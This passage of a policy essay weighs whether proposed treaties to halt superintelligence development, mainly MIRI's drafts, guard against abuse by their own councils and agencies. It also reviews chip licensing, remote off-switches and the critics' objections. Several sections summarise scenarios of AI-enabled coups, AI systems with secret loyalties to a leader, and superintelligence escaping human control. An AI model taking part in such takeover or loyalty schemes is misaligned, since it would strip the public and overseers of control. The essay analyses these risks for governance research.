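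The one exception is Article VI, which already makes the future agency responsible for adjusting both thresholds. The agency may also lift the ban if it finds compelling evidence that it can safely build human-level AI and superintelligence. Since the same agency would carry out research on very powerful systems, it would be judging the safety of its own work and would have an interest in the result. States would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the upper threshold, but the treaty doesn't make clear whether they could overrule the agency. Governments would need to settle this before the agency opened, or they might already have given it the final decision.

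Article XII covers disputes between states about what the treaty means. The states concerned must consult and seek a settlement by peaceful means of their choice, under Article 33 of the UN Charter. Those means include arbitration and courts, but neither state could force the other to use them. The agency would not be a party to the treaty, so a country that objected to its conduct could use this procedure only against another state.

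The whistleblower clause has a similar gap. It protects people who report "unlawful or dangerous artificial intelligence development practices" to a state or a trusted international agency. An employee could probably rely on it to report the agency for training a dangerous model, but could not rely on it to report a director for taking money to keep a threshold high unless some unsafe development had resulted.

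Miotti would let a state withdraw on six months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, wording familiar from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Unlike both MIRI drafts, the withdrawal clause does not require the state to surrender its chips first. An agency that bullied its members would know it could lose them, but a government planning to build a forbidden system could withdraw in the same way.

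### Checks built into the chips

Al Ramiah and colleagues focus mainly on how a pause could work physically and leave open who would run it. For some controls they suggest a national regulator or a treaty organisation, and for others an alliance of chip-producing countries or a council under the G7, the OECD or the UN. The paper has no decision rule to criticise, but its controls would give considerable power to whoever held them.

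Offline licensing is the best example. A chip would come with a fixed budget of FLOP, and once that ran out, the owner would need a new licence from the authority. Without one, the chip would shut down or run extremely slowly. The licence could arrive on a physical device, so the system would work without an internet connection, and manufacturers could add a basic version to existing chips through a software update. Renewal might normally be automatic, but the authority could refuse it if someone had moved the chip to a prohibited country or if the chip had links to a "disallowed actor", which the paper doesn't define.

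Under this system, the authority could act against the Kenyan university with 12 chips simply by not renewing its licence. Nobody would have to lower a threshold, order an inspection or vote, and the university would find it hard to tell a deliberate refusal from a backlog. The paper sets no deadline for an answer and gives the university no right to reasons or an appeal. Under MIRI's November draft, Kenya could at least ask the United States or China to veto the change that had affected the university.

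Sanctions lists could also be abused. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that cloud companies check the identity and plans of anyone who wants large amounts of compute, as banks check new customers. They suggest that these checks might follow the UN Security Council's sanctions list or the US Treasury's. The Treasury draws up its own list, so if cloud companies around the world adopted it for AI, a US official could cut a foreign laboratory off from large-scale computing without a decision by any international body.

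The paper does contain some protection against misuse, all of it technical.

- Open designs. The designs of the secure processor and its tamper-resistant case would be open source, so any country could confirm that the limits apply equally to everyone. This would make it harder to hide a back door that spares one state's chips. It would not reveal why the authority had refused somebody a licence.
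- Shared keys. A chip could encrypt a finished model so that nobody could release it without a key, and several parties might have to turn their keys together. One government could then not wave its own company's model through. But each keyholder could also sit on a rival's model indefinitely, and the paper does not ask for joint approval of refusals.
- Private proofs. A small supervising processor could show that a chip had kept to the rules without exposing the owner's other work. An inspector would have less to steal. The paper estimates that this hardware needs several years of research.

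National agencies would also keep much of the power to act. In the chip-tracking scheme, for example, the international body might only maintain the register and flag suspicious cases, while customs officers and export authorities decided how to respond. A malicious flag would harm a company only if some government believed it or found it convenient. This modestly protects companies in countries with independent officials, but less so where the government wants an excuse to act against them.

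The treatment of thresholds is less reassuring. Al Ramiah and colleagues recommend that a panel of experts revise the thresholds, and they want regulators to be able to act quickly. Their model is the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update compute thresholds without full approval by the Parliament. However, the Parliament or the member governments can still block such an update by objecting in time, and the paper's proposal leaves out this veto.

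Like Hausenloy and colleagues, they list weaknesses freely. They give a limitation for each of the four precedents they discuss: nuclear safeguards, the chemical weapons ban, the American programme for Covid vaccines and the Wassenaar Arrangement on export controls. All four limitations concern weak enforcement or the difficulty of getting countries to cooperate, and none concerns misuse of the system by inspectors or member states.

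### Five institutions and an adjudicator

The Framework Convention is the strongest counterexample. Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose an AI safety protocol that would sort systems into four levels of risk. Systems with negligible global risk would face no common rules, and those with manageable risk would need a licence. Riskier systems could exist only in a joint international laboratory, and nobody could build the most dangerous ones until adequate safety measures existed.

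The plan divides the work among five institutions. A political council would set risk levels and decide on enforcement, and a scientific commission would assess how dangerous particular systems are. An agency would write standards and monitor states, a laboratory would do joint research, and an adjudicator would settle disputes. The plan is preliminary, and some of these bodies could be existing organisations with new duties.

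The division matters most for the laboratory, which would hold the same kind of monopoly as MAGIC. The laboratory could train a system above the licensing ceiling only if the agency recommended it, the council authorised it, and the expected global benefits justified the run. The commission could supply a risk estimate from people outside the laboratory, whereas in MAGIC the researchers who wanted to build the next model would belong to the organisation that decided whether the last one was safe.

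Companies would also deal with more than one authority. The agency would write the standards and accredit national organisations to issue licences and carry out audits. It would do this itself only in countries without such an organisation. When someone broke the rules, the agency would recommend a response, and the council or the member states would act on it. An official with a grudge against a company would need help from several other people, some in another country.

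The protocol's principles give the adjudicator standards to apply. Restrictions must be proportionate to the risk and do as little damage as possible to innovation, prosperity, privacy and liberty. The wider convention adds that joint action should intrude on national sovereignty no more than necessary. This wording would serve a government well if it thought the agency had gone too far. None of the other three texts contains a comparable standard for judging overreach.

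Its practical value would depend partly on the same paper's advice for cases where scientists disagree about a system's risk. Cass-Beggs and colleagues recommend that regulators then rely on the most conservative estimates. If Kenya argued that a licence requirement for 12 chips was disproportionate, the agency could cite the highest reasonable estimate of the risk, and Kenya would have to show that even this estimate did not justify the rule. That approach may be sensible when the possible harm is a global catastrophe, but it would make overreach hard to prove.

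The adjudicator is also weaker than its title suggests. Its listed tasks include settling disputes between states, but not between a state and the agency or the council. A broader task, adjudicating international law on AI risk, might cover such cases if the judges interpreted it broadly. They would apply existing international law and any legal frameworks the council had adopted, then send their findings to the council and recommend remedies or penalties.

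That could work well enough for a complaint about the agency, because the council would be a separate institution and might welcome a judge's help in controlling the agency's staff. But if the complaint were about the council itself, the judge's recommendation would go to the body accused. Cass-Beggs and colleagues also leave open who would sit on the council, how it would vote and who would appoint the judges. They want a "legitimate and globally representative process" for decisions about risks to all of humanity, which points towards wide membership but doesn't settle how many votes a small country would have. So the most careful of the four plans, like MIRI's drafts, restrains officials much better than it restrains the states that direct them.

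People and companies would have even less access. The adjudicator could hear cases from countries with inadequate laws, for example on liability. This would presumably help someone injured by an AI system, but it would be hard to extend to a laboratory that the agency had wrongly closed.

The convention might eventually do more, since the later protocols that Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose as possibilities include one to prevent concentrations of power in the control of AI. If it covered the council and the joint laboratory, it would treat the regime's own power as one of the dangers to manage. But their descriptions of the risk suggest that it would mainly target companies that gain too much political influence and governments that use AI for surveillance and repression. In discussing the governance problems still to solve, they ask how to measure safety, persuade states to join and verify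 that members comply.

### Counting the clauses

Counting gives a rough idea of the balance in three of these texts. The count for Miotti's treaty covers every paragraph in Articles II to XII, numbered or not, including both paragraphs numbered 3 in Article VIII. It excludes the definitions and closing formalities. The count for the Pause Button covers individual mechanisms, such as offline licensing or export controls. The count for the Framework Convention covers the main bullet points in the appendix that assigns functions to the five institutions.

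A unit counts under noncompliance if any part of it would help detect, report, stop or punish rule-breaking. It counts under abuse if any part would let someone block, review, reverse or punish a use of power by the governing body, or would make misuse of that power harder to hide. Some units count under both.

| Text | Units | On noncompliance | On abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-cap treaty | 29 paragraphs | 13 | 0 |
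| Pause Button | 11 mechanisms | 11 | 2 |
| Framework Convention | 17 functions | 7 | 3 |

The figures depend on debatable choices. Miotti's count rises from zero to four if the paragraphs on yearly conferences are treated as supervision of the agency. The Pause Button's count of two covers the open designs and the shared keys, and including the private proofs would raise it to three. In the Framework Convention, two of the three functions counted under abuse belong to the adjudicator, which would probably spend most of its time on noncompliance, so a stricter reader might count only the rule that the council must authorise the laboratory's largest runs.

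The rows use different units, so each can only be read on its own. Thirteen paragraphs to none is lopsided, but some imbalance is normal. A tax code contains far more rules for taxpayers than rules against corrupt collectors, which doesn't mean its drafters approve of corruption. Miotti's count is also zero partly because the agency is postponed, and there is little point in regulating the staff of an organisation that does not yet exist.

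The number of provisions also doesn't show how strong they are. A single sentence allowing companies to sue the agency would do more to prevent abuse than a dozen paragraphs on cooperation and good faith. Two of the Framework Convention's three entries in the table end in a recommendation that the council may ignore.

### A small circle of authors

Several of these texts also share contributors or sources. Miotti wrote the compute-cap treaty, co-wrote the MAGIC paper and went on to lead ControlAI, a campaign group that published *A Narrow Path* in 2024. The treaty borrows principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention and an earlier 2023 proposal, the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC). Al Ramiah and colleagues, one of whom works for the campaign group PauseAI, took most of their mechanisms from researchers at MIRI. If these writers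 share a blind spot, finding it in several documents should not count as several independent findings. The CIGI team, the one that proposed an adjudicator, is somewhat separate from this group.

*A Narrow Path* has three phases. Countries would first pass laws to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. International institutions would then keep the system from collapsing, and scientists would use the time to learn how to build powerful AI that people can control. The executive summary names rivalry between governments and rogue development as the threats to stability. It does not name misuse of the new institutions, although the announcement introducing it mentions the dangers of a response that one party imposes on everyone else. The summary also mentions no tribunal, but it describes none of the institutions in detail, so the full plan may include one. For TAISC, this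 comparison likewise covers only what Miotti took from it. This evidence is too limited to count either plan for or against the complaint.

A reader's comment under the announcement of *A Narrow Path* proposes a more specific check than anything in the summary. The reader worried that companies would hesitate to use an emergency switch on their own systems because shutting down would be costly. The reader suggested giving the switch to the regulator, which could act immediately, and letting companies sue for damages afterwards if the regulator used it needlessly. None of the four blueprints in the table offers companies that remedy.

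## The case that the blueprints neglect abuse

Gaps in an agency's rules matter less when people have other ways to protect themselves. A company mistreated by its national regulator can go to court, lobby politicians or move abroad, and anyone can check whether another country handles the same problem better. Critics of global AI control fear an authority with very large powers and few of these restraints. Together, their points form a four-step argument, though no single critic makes all of it.

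### The argument in four steps

The powers are large enough to worry even researchers who see a good deal of promise in governing AI through chips. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) examine a "compute reserve", in which governments would buy most or all of the newest AI chips at market prices, then sell or lease them at whatever pace seemed safe. If progress looked too fast, governments might fill only half of each order from the past six months and keep the rest. Sastry and colleagues warn that this could give excessive power to the member states, or to the individual officials in charge. They add that societies rarely let officials set the pace of a whole technical field, and that such a power "could doubtless be misused in many ways". They have similar worries about switches that disable chips remotely, and about schemes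 in which several parties must approve a training run, since each party could block everybody else.

People would also find it hard to leave. In an essay for the Cato Institute, the legal scholar Ilya Somin argues that world government is dangerous because those it harmed could not "vote with their feet". Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, a study for the free-market R Street Institute, argues that global controls would fail partly because developers can increasingly move to whichever country treats them best. Anyone designing a ban would therefore try to prevent such moves, and the better they succeeded, the fewer people could escape an abusive regime. Governments could withdraw from the treaty, but both MIRI drafts would make them give up their large clusters first. This part of the argument is much weaker against Miotti's compute-cap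 treaty, which has no such condition.

People who cannot leave a governance regime need a way to complain about it. Sastry and colleagues want legal safeguards on any control of computing power. For national regulators, they suggest public consultation on new rules, whistleblower protection, internal inspectors general, judicial review and public reports. A country with working courts already has much of what these safeguards require, but an international body has no court above it unless its drafters provide one, and MIRI's drafts do not provide one.

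The last step comes from the economist Bryan Caplan, who wrote an essay on totalitarianism for a 2008 book about global catastrophes. Caplan asks why the worst regimes of the twentieth century did not last. Nazi Germany lost a war within thirteen years, and the Soviet Union and China became far less murderous after Stalin and Mao died. In draft passages posted on Econlib (2005), Caplan attributes this to succession. A totalitarian state survives only if its next leaders still believe in it. If it lets them see freer countries, they may lose faith, but if it shuts those countries out, it falls behind. A world government would escape this dilemma because no freer countries would exist.

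For an AI agency, the equivalent of a freer country would be one with looser limits. If that country trained large models for ten years without harm, everyone would learn that the agency had been too strict. Under a complete ban, nobody runs that experiment, so the agency's own tests become the main evidence on whether the world still needs the agency. Supporters of a ban would reply that the experiment is what they fear. Their fear may be justified, but the agency's evidence would still go largely unchallenged.

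In the final text quoted by Econlib (2008), Caplan gives a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years, by any route, and last at least a thousand more. Caplan admits that the estimate involves guesswork, and the post adds that nobody should lose sleep over it. In the scenario relevant to AI, exaggerated fears of doomsday persuade countries to unite, and "unification itself is the greater threat". But an agency that limits AI training is far from a world government. Its member states would keep their own armies, courts, elections and newspapers, so people could still compare free countries with unfree ones. The fourth step applies fully only to a body that could itself become a government.

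### What the critics were addressing

Thierer's study appeared in June 2023, more than two years before MIRI's drafts. It criticizes an open letter that asked for a six-month pause in training the largest models, and proposals by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that include worldwide surveillance of dangerous research. Thierer asks who would set up, fund and run such a system, and expects researchers to avoid useful work for fear that officials monitoring them would leak their trade secrets. In a later blog post, Thierer accused some policymakers of trading a hypothetical danger from AI for a real one, authoritarian control of computing and science.

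Much of the 2023 study argues instead that states would ignore or cheat on any agreement. The Soviet Union, for example, signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons but secretly built them on a massive scale. This objection is hard to reconcile with the fear of tyranny, since a regime too weak to restrain governments seems unlikely to oppress them. Both objections can hold if the regime misses determined cheats but heavily burdens people who obey the law. In that case, the likely victims would be universities and small countries, and the major powers would have little to fear.

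According to a summary, the July 2025 blog post *Escaping the AI Safety Dystopia* attacks *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), a MIRI workshop paper that preceded both drafts. The post calls the paper's plan an "unsettlingly authoritarian roadmap" and objects to compulsory off-switches in chips, chip tracking and centralised data centres as open to corruption and abuse. It prefers voluntary standards, liability insurance and cryptographic proofs of compliance, though it concedes that central control works faster in a sudden crisis. Several of the measures it opposes reappear in the November draft, so the criticism applies fairly well to that draft too. But the workshop paper is about technical capacities, and criticism of it doesn't show whether the later treaty text restrains the people who use them.

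Dean Ball, who helped write the US government's AI Action Plan as a White House adviser, was responding to an even shorter text from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. In October 2025 the institute called for a ban on superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that developers would build it safely, along with strong public support. In Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a recorded debate, Ball argues that theory alone can't settle whether superintelligence would be safe, so someone has to build at least large parts of the system and study it under controlled conditions. Under a ban, only a specially authorised group could do so, and Ball expects the result to be a monopoly, perhaps a "global governmental cartel".

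Ball's objection to the statement depends on the word "until". In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that a plain call never to build superintelligence would have drawn no protest. Mowshowitz doubts this, and also rejects the assumption that a ban requires a global organisation with unchecked power. Another respondent pointed out that countries already forbid unsafe technologies without creating such an organisation. The statement proposes no institution, so Ball and the people replying were each imagining a different one.

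### Bodies that build AI and bodies that forbid it

Ball's cartel is dangerous because it would own the technology that everyone else had given up. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note labelled work in progress, explains how such a project could come to rule. The project's builders must decide whose instructions the AI follows, and the obvious choice is the project's own board. If AI then improves extremely fast, the project soon has superintelligence while everyone else is far behind. It might automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army, disarm other states and prevent anyone from catching up. Other people would then have only as much power as the project chose to give them. Forethought does not treat this outcome as certain, because it depends on how fast AI improves, for how long, and how much the project needs outsiders along the way.

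An international project would let the other governments resist if one turned authoritarian. But a consortium would have more military power than a single country, might control the entire chip supply chain, and would leave fewer strong states outside to threaten it. Forethought still favours a joint project, run by democracies under a temporary arrangement that they must renegotiate after a set number of years. The project would also give countries outside it large benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty.

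Sastry and colleagues, too, direct their strongest warning at this kind of body. They discuss a "CERN for AI", a joint laboratory modelled on the European physics centre, and cite the MAGIC proposal among others. They see advantages, such as giving worried members a chance to halt the work before its next phase. But they say the laboratory could be one of the most radical expansions of international organisations' power in history, and fear that an "oppressive or illegitimate government" could end up monopolising the technology. They also find no wide agreement on how to govern such a laboratory, and doubt that existing proposals have solved the problem. These criticisms can't fairly be quoted against MIRI's drafts, which would not create a laboratory.

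An agency that only forbids AI has much less for anyone to seize than a project that builds superintelligence. Its inspectors and chip registers are useful only while governments cooperate. MIRI's Coalition Technical Body would soon be powerless if the United States and China stopped funding it and sharing intelligence with it. A project with an obedient superintelligence, however, might no longer need its founders. Much of the damage from a corrupt ban is also reversible. A government can reopen a laboratory that inspectors closed out of spite, though it can't recover the lost years.

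The difficulty of leaving and the lack of a forum are just as serious for this second kind of body. So are selective enforcement, spying and the misuse of remote off-switches. None of these problems requires the agency to own a powerful model.

The distinction can also stop holding over time. MIRI's agreement is meant to prevent the "premature" creation of superintelligence, which implies that someone may eventually build it. Both drafts allow exceptions to the training limits, and an exception for one favoured laboratory would create the authorised group that Ball describes. A council member could also build superintelligence in secret. The reward would be unusually high because its competitors had stopped, and under the November draft the member could veto a finding against itself. But the other council member would be watching closely, which is a real deterrent.

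| Critic | What the criticism addresses | Does it depend on the body building AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Caplan | World government in general | No, but it assumes far wider powers than a ban needs |
| Somin | World government in general | No |
| Thierer | Bostrom's surveillance proposals and the 2023 pause letter | No |
| Sastry and colleagues | A range of controls on computing power | Only the warning about a joint laboratory |
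| *Escaping the AI Safety Dystopia* | MIRI's workshop paper of July 2025 | No |
| Ball | The October 2025 statement | Mostly |
| Forethought | The first project to build AGI | Yes |

None of these critics examines a draft treaty article by article, so none can settle what the drafts lack. They are also less independent than their number in the table suggests, because Sastry and colleagues cite both Caplan's and Thierer's warnings about concentrated power.

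### How far the chip limit would have to fall

Better algorithms could push an agency to expand its mandate quickly, as the critics fear. MIRI cites an estimate that they reduce the computation needed for a given level of AI capability by a factor of about three each year. Both drafts restrict research partly to slow this down. If those restrictions failed completely and the agency still wanted to keep the same capability out of reach of undeclared hardware, it would have to lower its limit of 16 H100s by two-thirds every year. After *t* years the limit would be 16 ÷ 3ᵗ chips, which reaches a single chip at *t* = ln 16 / ln 3, or about 2.5 years.

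| Time since the limit was 16 | New limit, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 12 |
| 8 months | 8 |
| 15 months | 4 |
| 2.5 years | 1 |
| 5 years | about one-fifteenth |

The Kenyan university with 12 chips would reach the limit after about three months, even if nobody acted improperly. After 2.5 years, the rules would apply to hardware worth about $31,000 at 2025 prices. Officials would also decide on each reduction separately, so outsiders would repeatedly have to judge whether the motive was safety or control.

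The result depends heavily on how much the research ban slows progress. If the ban halved the rate of progress, so that the computation needed fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year, the limit would reach one chip in five years. If the factor were only 1.1, it would take 29 years. An agency that controlled research weakly would come under pressure to inspect ever smaller computers. Effective control would let it leave small machines alone for longer, but officials would then be deciding which ideas people may work on.

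An agency could avoid this choice by letting some capabilities spread. Sastry and colleagues expect controls on computing to delay dangerous capabilities more than prevent them permanently, and they want society to use the extra time to build defences. That would work for a model that helps people write malicious code, if software became more secure in the meantime. MIRI could allow less of this spread, because it expects a single superintelligence to be catastrophic wherever it appears.

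Sastry and colleagues' first safeguard, an exemption for small-scale computing, would also be harder to maintain. The rules they have in mind cover training runs that cost about $100 million, far more than any university laboratory or start-up could afford. MIRI's limit starts at about the size of a university cluster and would then fall. Thierer's objection to mass surveillance seems exaggerated when the rules cover only large data centres, which are few and easy to find, but it becomes much more reasonable if inspectors have to look for single chips in offices and homes.

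Other pressures would widen the mandate even if the limit stayed where it was. As companies use more computing power, a fixed threshold covers more of them, a worry that Sastry and colleagues raise about identity checks on cloud customers. Ball adds that a regulator that can block models for safety reasons will attract people who want it to block them for other reasons, such as protecting jobs, and that established businesses could use it to hold off competitors. Ball was discussing a national licensing agency, which answers to one set of politicians. Under the November draft, lobbyists would have to persuade both Washington and Beijing, and most would probably fail unless the two governments already shared their goal.

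### What a missing clause can prove

An agency may badly need safeguards that its designers left out for reasons other than neglect. Scher and colleagues describe their text as an example of an agreement, and Barnett, Scher and Abecassis call their workshop paper a starting point, "rather than the final word". Technical researchers who wanted to show that a ban was possible might concentrate on chips and leave appeals to lawyers. The workshop paper's abstract also lists concentration of power among the dangers of AI, so the three had at least considered the problem in another form. The absence of an article does not by itself show that the designers would oppose including it in a real treaty.

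MIRI's drafts are detailed enough to give a government 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint, so they could also have specified who hears complaints about the council, but they don't. The November draft also removed the right of appeal that the September draft gave governments. That change shows only what the drafters preferred, however, and they expected others to rewrite the text.

Diplomats might well fill the gaps, but they would start with the ones that hurt their own countries. The United States and China would insist on protection from each other, but neither has much reason to insist on a court that could overrule the council they control. Kenya would have a reason, but it might not see the text until the two had agreed on it, and it would probably face sanctions if it stayed out.

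The critics can therefore defend a narrower charge than neglect, that the designs may be inadequate. Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that existing proposals for joint laboratories might not contain a satisfactory form of governance, which criticises the designs without judging the designers' motives. The same criticism applies to MIRI's drafts, since neither contains a way to overrule a council that abuses its powers. Showing that the drafters don't care about such abuse would take more evidence, and MIRI's decision to leave the council's powers unchanged in 2026 is only slight evidence of it.

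## The drafters' case that the greater danger lies elsewhere

In a November report of more than fifty pages, Scher and colleagues give only two paragraphs to the question "Won't this plan enable authoritarianism?" They concede that someone could misuse at least three parts of the agreement they drafted: gathering AI hardware into central sites, monitoring training runs and tracking researchers. Their main reply is that the present course carries a far greater risk of authoritarian rule.

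### A few people with a superintelligence

Scher and colleagues argue that a superintelligence that reliably does what its owners want could give those owners unmatched economic, military or technological power. They expect a private company to build it, perhaps with help from government agencies and with little public oversight, so control would rest with "perhaps 1-10 individuals". Little would then stop those people from making their rule permanent. The agreement removes this danger by preventing anyone from building superintelligence.

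Scher and colleagues don't explain how they arrived at the figure, but other researchers share the fear behind it. Coups have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that leaders could replace these people with AI systems loyal to the leaders alone, and that the head of an AI project could build systems with secret loyalties. One person or a very small group could then seize power, even in an established democracy. In its later note on world government, however, Forethought considers a private company less likely to rule the world than a government or an international consortium, because the company's own government has far more force and can monitor it. The few people in control might therefore be politicians or generals instead of executives.

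This argument assumes that developers will keep a superintelligence under control, but the drafters expect them to fail. Scher and colleagues think that companies are not on track to make one safe, and nobody could rule through a machine that had escaped control. Their main view is that the race probably ends in human extinction, which would be worse than almost any abuse by an agency. The passage about 1 to 10 individuals matters most to readers who worry more about tyrants than about AI escaping control.

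### The option missing from the comparison

Scher and colleagues compare two futures, the race and the agreement. Many of the agreement's critics would prefer a third, with similar limits on AI but also a court, an outside auditor and a vote for smaller states. Even if an agency without these checks is better than the race, it is reasonable to want them, because an agency with them should be better still unless they would weaken enforcement. The drafters don't argue in this passage that they would.

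Even people who share the drafters' fear can find it hard to weigh the two dangers. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, accepts that unrestrained development could kill everyone and wants governments to be able to slow it down. Carlsmith's central worry about international restraint is that many versions of it concentrate power. Carlsmith argues that a body resembling a world government might be undesirable even if it greatly reduced the risk of losing control of AI. Milder restraints, such as strict national regulation or a leading company using its head start to work on safety, put less power in one place but are less reliable than a global ban, because others may keep racing.

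Carlsmith also gives a reason to think that the enforcer might need less power than the drafters propose. In an invented example, two countries are racing to build superintelligence. The chance of extinction is 50% if your country gets there first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if both hold back. If the rival is racing, your country does better to race too. But if the rival holds back, racing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, so a government that believed these figures would probably hold back too, though it would need proof that the rival had stopped.

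MIRI wrote its drafts for a world in which leaders already take the danger seriously. Two governments that believed something like Carlsmith's figures would need to inspect each other extensively but would seldom need to threaten each other. The harsher powers would be mainly for use against other countries, which would also have the least control over how those powers were used. But Carlsmith warns that some leaders may not believe in the danger and would race regardless of what others did, so there is still a case for penalties.

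### Leaving the details to negotiators

The drafters' second defence is that they never meant to supply a finished text. MIRI wrote its September draft after members of Congress and others had asked for concrete proposals. It calls the draft "a starting point, not an ending point" and admits that it may contain foolish mistakes. Malo Bourgon, who leads MIRI, said in Clearer Thinking's interview *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026) that the institute's six-person technical governance team cannot "one-shot a treaty". He said diplomats and other experts would have to work out where MIRI was right and wrong.

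It would be unfair to expect six people to write a complete appeals procedure. But the precedent Scher and colleagues cite for leaving details open only partly supports them. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty left the details of inspection to separate agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out the inspections, so each inspected country helped set its own terms. Under the November draft, most countries would have no say when the CTB revised its methods.

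The defence is also more convincing for numerical limits than for institutions. Negotiators could raise the cluster limit from 16 chips to 32 without changing anything else. Adding a court that could overrule the council would change who makes the final decision under almost every article, and the two leading powers have little reason to accept that.

### A smaller centre under the same two governments

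Scher and colleagues centralise only the functions that they think must be central. They had already considered the danger of a captured agency by September. In its notes to the September draft, MIRI warned that countries might not trust the agency to act independently of its most powerful members. It also acknowledged that the draft gave the technical staff "significant power", and suggested dividing up the staff's responsibilities and using different procedures for changing a definition depending on how much the change would matter. This counts against the harshest version of the charge of neglect.

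The vetoes in the November draft relieve the United States and China of the worry about capture, but they don't protect anyone else when those two countries agree. The draft also keeps the same procedure for all emergency changes, even though redrawing the boundaries of restricted research could end a scientist's career, while lowering a compute threshold might only delay a product.

A smaller central body is not necessarily less intrusive, either. If American and Chinese intelligence services did much of the checking, a company in Brazil would have to reveal at least as much and would have more reason to worry about who had its secrets.

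Abecassis, one of the four drafters, has since described the agreement as a defensive military coalition, like those that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat. The comparison helps explain why the strongest members would lead. But a wartime coalition can dissolve when the enemy surrenders, while this one might have to last for decades. Smaller members couldn't easily tell when they would regain their independence.

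### Powers that governments already have

The drafters also point out that much of what they propose has precedent. The US government already conducts extensive surveillance, including of Americans. It also controls exports of sensitive technology, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research.

In an August talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) used examples from American nuclear regulation to show that a ban on AI research is less outlandish than it sounds. Under the "born secret" doctrine, some nuclear information is secret from the moment someone thinks of it. Every American nuclear power plant has two resident inspectors, who could be a model for auditors inside AI companies. Scher also cautioned the audience against concluding that such a ban would be normal or easy.

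The precedents do show that governments can run such controls, but they are weaker evidence that officials won't abuse that power, and the example of a country surveilling its own citizens does little to reassure. Two of Scher's cases also went to court. A dispute with the magazine *The Progressive* brought the born-secret doctrine before a district court, and *Bernstein v. United States* challenged export controls on cryptography. Neither set a strongly binding precedent, as Scher explained, but in both cases the people under restriction could argue against the government in court. A developer with a complaint against the CTB would have no such forum.

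Scher also suggested limits on where researchers may go. The United States works hard to prevent members of its military and intelligence services from defecting to its enemies, and Scher said governments could use similar methods with AI researchers. But people who join an intelligence service know that such restrictions come with the job, while graduate students in machine learning have not agreed to them.

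Few people would be monitored. Scher put the technical staff of the top AI companies at 1,000 to 2,000, and a wider group that includes hardware companies at about 100,000. Watching them would fall far short of the mass surveillance that Thierer fears. But the burden on those watched could be heavy: interviews with foreign officials, forbidden subjects and perhaps travel restrictions.

### Safeguards at home

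Scher and colleagues sensibly suggest using multilateral controls, narrowly defined authority and transparency to limit misuse of any new powers the agreement would give a government over its own people. A domestic agency in each country would enforce the research rules, and most researchers would probably deal with it more often than with the CTB. In a country with independent courts, researchers might be well protected.

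The suggestions concern domestic enforcement, however, and would be harder to apply to the international body. The council is already under joint control, which does little to protect anyone both members want to harm. Its authority over most research is narrower than in September, but developers of monitored training runs could use only techniques on a whitelist that the CTB maintains. The CTB could therefore block a new method by not adding it to the list, without having to show that the method is dangerous.

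Transparency is the weakest of the three at the international level. According to MIRI, the CTB may share summaries of its model tests, but the Director-General may release the details only when necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. Details suggesting that the limits were too strict would probably not meet that standard, so a Director-General who wanted to keep the limits could withhold those details without breaking the rules.

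### Whom MIRI would trust

In the Clearer Thinking interview, host Spencer Greenberg said that even a controllable superintelligence would be worrying because of the power it would give its owner. Bourgon agreed, and asked whether people should trust companies, governments or individuals with such a system, and whether anyone knows how to govern it democratically. Bourgon didn't ask the same questions about the council that would enforce a halt, although someone would have to answer them for the council first.

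Bourgon responded to people who fear an "international police state" by conceding that a ban enforced through surveillance and concentrated power could look like one, and said those were "worlds that I don't want to live in". The alternative would rely partly on taboo. Tens of thousands of people have the skills to alter the genes people pass on to their children, but scientists who try it lose their funding and their colleagues' respect. If AI researchers came to see building superintelligence the same way, inspectors could concentrate on large training runs instead of trying to catch everyone.

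This answer is better than most in the November report, because an agency that watches fewer people has fewer opportunities to mistreat them. But it depends on scientists giving up far larger rewards than genetic engineers do, and a taboo among scientists would not restrain the council.

Bourgon also gave an example that supports the other side. Greenberg suggested that governments had slowed nuclear power almost to a halt, and Bourgon called this a tragedy in which the world lost enormous benefits because of an exaggerated story about the risks. The example shows how restrictions can outlast the evidence for them, even where some countries remain free to choose differently, though it was a mistake more than an abuse of power.

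### Time to build institutions

Finally, the drafters argue that a halt would give the world time to create the institutions that superintelligence requires. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes another group's plan for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, which would spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a year and so reduce the danger of concentrated power. Bourgon sees MIRI's agreement as a stopgap for about 10 to 20 years.

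Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might want, among other things, a long record of success in safety research and a globally monitored project to develop AI with due caution before they lift the restrictions. Leaders might also insist on a solution to the concentration of power. Forethought and Ball are alarmed by this kind of joint project, so it would be well worth spending ten years working out how to govern one.

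None of this helps with the council and the CTB, which would have their powers from the start. MIRI does propose that, before the agreement, the two countries first promise not to use AI against critical infrastructure, then tell each other about major training runs, and later test verification methods together. They could also use those years to design a complaints procedure for everyone else, but MIRI's summary of these steps doesn't include one.

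By the drafters' reasoning, the longer the race continues, the more power an agency would need to stop it, and the more its safeguards would matter. Their agreement mainly restricts training. Scher and colleagues write that if a company first trains a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would also have to control the use of models, with more invasive measures. In May 2026 Bourgon said that Anthropic's Mythos seemed at least as good as most of the world's experts at finding and exploiting software flaws, and proposed that the United States and China keep such models from spreading freely.

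### What would settle the comparison

The drafters would have a much stronger case if they could show that an agency's abuses would be milder, or easier to reverse, than the outcomes they fear. A rough test is that the agreement is worth having if

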